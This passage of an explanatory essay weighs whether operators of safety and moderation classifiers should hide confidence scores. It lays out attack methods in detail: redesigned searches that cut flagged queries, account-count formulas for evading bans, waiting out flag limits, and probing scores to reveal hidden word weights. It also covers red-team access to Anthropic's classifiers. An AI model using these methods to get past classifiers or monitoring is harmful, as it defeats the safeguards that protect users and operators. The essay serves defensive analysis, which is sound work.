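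The researchers then redesigned four of the attacks to approach the boundary from the allowed side in small steps. The new versions reached the same distortion with 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries. The largest reduction was for OPT, an early and inefficient attack, but the redesigned OPT still used 686 flagged queries, compared with 953 for the original HopSkipJump. The redesigned HopSkipJump used the fewest flagged queries in tests that measured straight-line distance, but it sent about 1,400 times as many unflagged ones as the original. By contrast, one redesigned version of RayS used 1.8 times fewer flagged queries and 8% fewer unflagged ones than the original.

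On a commercial detector of adult images, the original RayS attack took 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The redesigned version took 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. If a platform closed accounts after seven flags, the redesigned attack would need 12 accounts and the original would need 25. These account numbers are hypothetical because the detector charged the same for every query, flagged or not.

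An attacker may also need many accounts to send the unflagged queries. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, estimate that the redesigned HopSkipJump sends about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. Suppose a platform closes accounts after ten violations and allows 2,400 posts a day, and the attacker opens a new account whenever the daily limit runs out. The flagged queries would then use up 10 accounts and the unflagged ones about 400. The figures from Debenedetti and colleagues imply about 1.1 million unflagged queries and 600 flagged ones, which would take roughly 470 and 60 accounts. The attacker could also wait instead of opening more accounts, since 60 accounts can send 1.1 million posts in about eight days.

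Salmani and colleagues therefore adjust the binary search to the ratio of the two costs, c*. Each step tests a point 1/(c* + 1) of the way from the allowed end of the remaining interval, instead of the midpoint. If a flagged query costs nine times as much as an unflagged one, the attacker starts a tenth of the way along. The reply is probably "allowed", which is less costly, and a "blocked" reply cuts the interval to a tenth. With a cost ratio of 1,000, ordinary binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as this method.

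They also changed how HopSkipJump estimates directions, moving its random trials slightly into the allowed region so that the classifier flags fewer of them. With a cost ratio of 2, the two changes barely mattered. With a ratio of 1,000 and the same total cost, they nearly halved the median distance between the altered image and the original, from 23.7 to 12.3. All these results are for images, and Salmani and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to language models because text can't change in small steps.

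### How many accounts a search would use

Suppose a hard-label search takes 100,000 queries, the classifier flags half of them, and the operator closes each account after 20 flags. The attacker needs 50,000 / 20 = 2,500 accounts. If scores made the search ten times shorter, with the same share flagged, the attacker would need 250. In general,

accounts = Q · f / k,

where Q is the number of queries, f is the share that the classifier flags, and k is the number of flags that close an account. Hiding scores increases Q and stricter closures reduce k, so the two measures multiply each other's effect.

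| Flags before closure | Accounts if scores are visible | Accounts if scores are hidden | Extra accounts from hiding scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 500 | 450 |
| 20 | 250 | 2,500 | 2,250 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |

If an operator hides scores and also closes accounts after 5 flags instead of 20, an attacker needs 10,000 accounts instead of 250. Hiding scores multiplies the number by 10, and the lower flag limit multiplies it by 4. Hiding scores does little for an operator who never closes accounts. At a free, anonymous service that accepts 1,000 queries a minute, the extra 90,000 queries would take the attacker 90 minutes.

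The operator can't close accounts after too few flags, because honest users get flagged too. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, an ordinary user collects 5 flags in about 500 messages and 20 in about 2,000. The operator can let old flags expire, but this also helps an attacker who is willing to wait.

The example assumes that the classifier flags half the queries in both searches, but Debenedetti and colleagues note that existing score-based attacks send almost only flagged queries. If the classifier flagged all 10,000 queries of the score-based search, the attacker would need 500 accounts, so hiding the scores would multiply the number of accounts needed by five instead of ten. If the hard-label search also took only twice as many queries as the score-based one, both would need the same number of accounts, and hiding the scores would gain nothing. In the rough comparison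 of attacks on film reviews, that ratio was about two.

An attacker who sees scores could improve on these attacks, however, because a score is informative even when the classifier allows the text. In the eight-word example, the attacker could start with eight neutral words and send messages that each restore only one original word. The totals would reveal every hidden weight, and none of these messages would reach the threshold of 3.2, since no word weighs more than 2.0.

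| What the attacker sees | Starting message | Queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total and verdict | Original | 10 | 9 |
| Total and verdict | Neutral | 10 | 0 |
| Verdict | Neutral, one pass | 10 | 5 |

Both searches that use the total end with the same message, with only two words replaced. Real text is harder to work with, because a neural network may score the same word differently in harmless and harmful sentences. Still, an operator may gain more by hiding scores than present attacks suggest.

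Hiding scores also slows the attacker when the operator limits the query rate. OWASP's *Input threats*, from a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries and takes about 167 hours at one query per minute. If scores cut that to 1,000 queries, the attack would take about 17 hours. Staff who review suspicious accounts once a day could easily miss the shorter attack. An attacker without scores could also finish in about 17 hours by splitting the 10,000 queries across ten accounts, so OWASP also suggests a cap on total use across all accounts.

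### Does it count as a defence?

Several security organisations recommend limiting what a model returns. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers in *Machine learning principles* to return only the required prediction unless a user or another process needs more. OWASP lists hiding confidence scores among its general defences, except where the attacker can run the same model or a similar one. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* also advises developers to restrict or obscure token probabilities and logit bias. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, warns in *Discover AI Model Outputs* that class scores can help attackers find weaknesses even though the end user doesn't need them.

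The main argument for hiding scores is that it has almost no downside for the operator. It needs no retraining or extra computing and, unlike adding noise to the verdicts, causes no new errors. It also stops the easiest attacks. Someone who downloads a score-based attack program can't use it unchanged on a service that returns only verdicts, and AISI says that verdict-only replies block most earlier attack algorithms.

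Others regard hiding scores as security through obscurity, because it fixes none of the classifier's weaknesses. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, by Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), draws a parallel with image classifiers, where many published defences only made the model's gradients useless to an attacker and other researchers easily got round them. AISI's verdict-only search, run on accounts exempt from bans, shows that skilled attackers don't need scores. The objection is sound against anyone who treats hidden scores as proof that a classifier is robust.

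Eykholt and colleagues criticise their field for judging each defence as if it had to stop every attack alone. They point out that a model is usually one part of a larger system, in which several imperfect defences can slow an attacker at each stage and give staff time to respond. They also found that the probing that existing attacks need is easy to distinguish from ordinary use. On this view, hiding scores is useful if it makes the attacker probe for longer while someone is monitoring the system. AISI similarly recommends also using monitoring that looks for patterns across many queries instead of judging each one separately.

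The two sides differ partly because they have different attackers in mind. Hiding scores may stop someone with a borrowed program and a few accounts, but it only delays a well-funded specialist. How much the specialist matters depends on whether others can reuse the specialist's result. If each abusive comment needs its own search, every commenter has to run the longer search. But if the same added text works on many harmful requests, as in the attacks by AISI and by Hayase and colleagues, one specialist can do the search and share the result. Hiding scores then protects the service only until the specialist succeeds, although the delay may give the operator time to notice the attack.

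### What honest parties lose

Hiding scores hurts deployers most, because it makes it harder for them to choose a threshold. A company with 1,000 comments labelled by its staff could use the scores from one run of the classifier to count how many harmful comments it would miss, and how many harmless ones it would block, at every threshold. If the classifier returned only verdicts, the company could count these errors at just one threshold. To test others, it would have to ask the provider or get a threshold setting of its own, and an attacker could use that setting to work out the scores anyway. A children's game and a support group for abuse survivors need different thresholds, so a single threshold chosen by the provider would probably suit neither.

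After launch, scores also let moderators read the most doubtful cases first, and they can reveal a change in the classifier before it affects any decisions. If an upgrade raises the average score of harmless messages from 0.10 to 0.30, a company that blocks at 0.5 may see few new blocks, even though harmless messages now score much closer to that threshold on average. NCSC acknowledges that visible outputs help people find out quickly that a system is behaving unexpectedly.

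Auditors need scores for a similar reason. An auditor might test a classifier on pairs of harmless messages that say the same thing in two dialects, where one dialect typically scores 0.30 and the other 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, the verdicts are identical, so an auditor who sees only the verdicts finds no difference. If a deployer later lowers the threshold to 0.4, the classifier starts blocking most of the messages in the second dialect. An auditor who had seen the scores could have warned the deployer.

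But an auditor doesn't always need open access to a live service. Anthropic built a classifier to identify worrying questions about nuclear technology, ran hundreds of artificial test prompts through it and shared the results with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. This is a weaker check than one in which the auditor chooses the texts, because Anthropic wrote and ran the prompts itself.

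The score would also be of some use to people who appeal against a block. It could show that the decision was close, or that the operator didn't apply its own published threshold. But they mostly need to know which rule the operator applied and to have a person read the text again, and a score of 0.83 provides neither. The operator can disclose the score during the appeal, after that person has read the text. This would be of little use to an attacker, who in the earlier example would have to file thousands of appeals and wait for each answer.

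Hiding scores from safety testers makes it harder for them to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company gave US and UK government testers direct access to classifier scores, which let them refine their attacks and do more targeted research. The testers found several ways past the classifiers, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. They also had early prototypes, unprotected models and internal documents, so their success doesn't show how much the scores helped. But if scores help testers find weaknesses faster, they probably help attackers too.

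### Scores for some, verdicts for others

Most of these losses fall on people the operator can identify, so the operator can give those people scores and return only verdicts to everyone else. NCSC recommends this approach, which it describes as a type of role-based access control. Trusted developers and maintainers get detailed outputs. People who need some transparency but aren't fully trusted get a summary, a chart, or less precise values at a slower rate. The default setting should be secure against common attacks.

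Hiding scores is simple for a chatbot or a comment section, because the deployer's servers receive the score and the end user sees only that the system has blocked the message. The deployer also has to keep the score out of other places where users might find it, since MITRE notes that attackers can discover such values in logs as well as in replies. Users lose a little information, but a short explanation of the rule would often help them more than a number.

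Whether to hide scores is harder to decide for the developer interface, because an attacker who signs up as a developer may get the scores that a finished product hides. The provider could ask for a verified identity, a paid account or a description of the product before it returns scores. Each requirement makes accounts harder for attackers to replace, but also burdens the small companies that benefit most from a free classifier. Even a vetted developer may pass scores on to users or lose control of an access key, so the provider still has to watch for misuse.

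A provider could instead give unvetted developers delayed scores. Setting a threshold takes one pass over a fixed set of texts, so the scores can arrive the next day. An attacker's search needs the scores from each step before it can choose the next one. The median score-based attack that Ilyas and colleagues ran on images took 231 steps, so it would take 231 days if scores came back once a day. An attacker could shorten this by sending many more texts at each step, or could use the instant verdicts. The delay would also rule out uses that need a score immediately, such as an AI agent deciding whether to retry a step. Delayed scores are untested for safety classifiers, but they would let a small company set its threshold without first proving who it is.

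Vetted access for testers depends on agreements that can change. UK AISI says its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute did not get a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release, when Anthropic could still have changed the safeguards in response to the institute's findings. University researchers and journalists often have no such agreement. They can still report texts that get past the classifier if an operator hides scores from the public, but they can't show how close the texts it caught came to passing.
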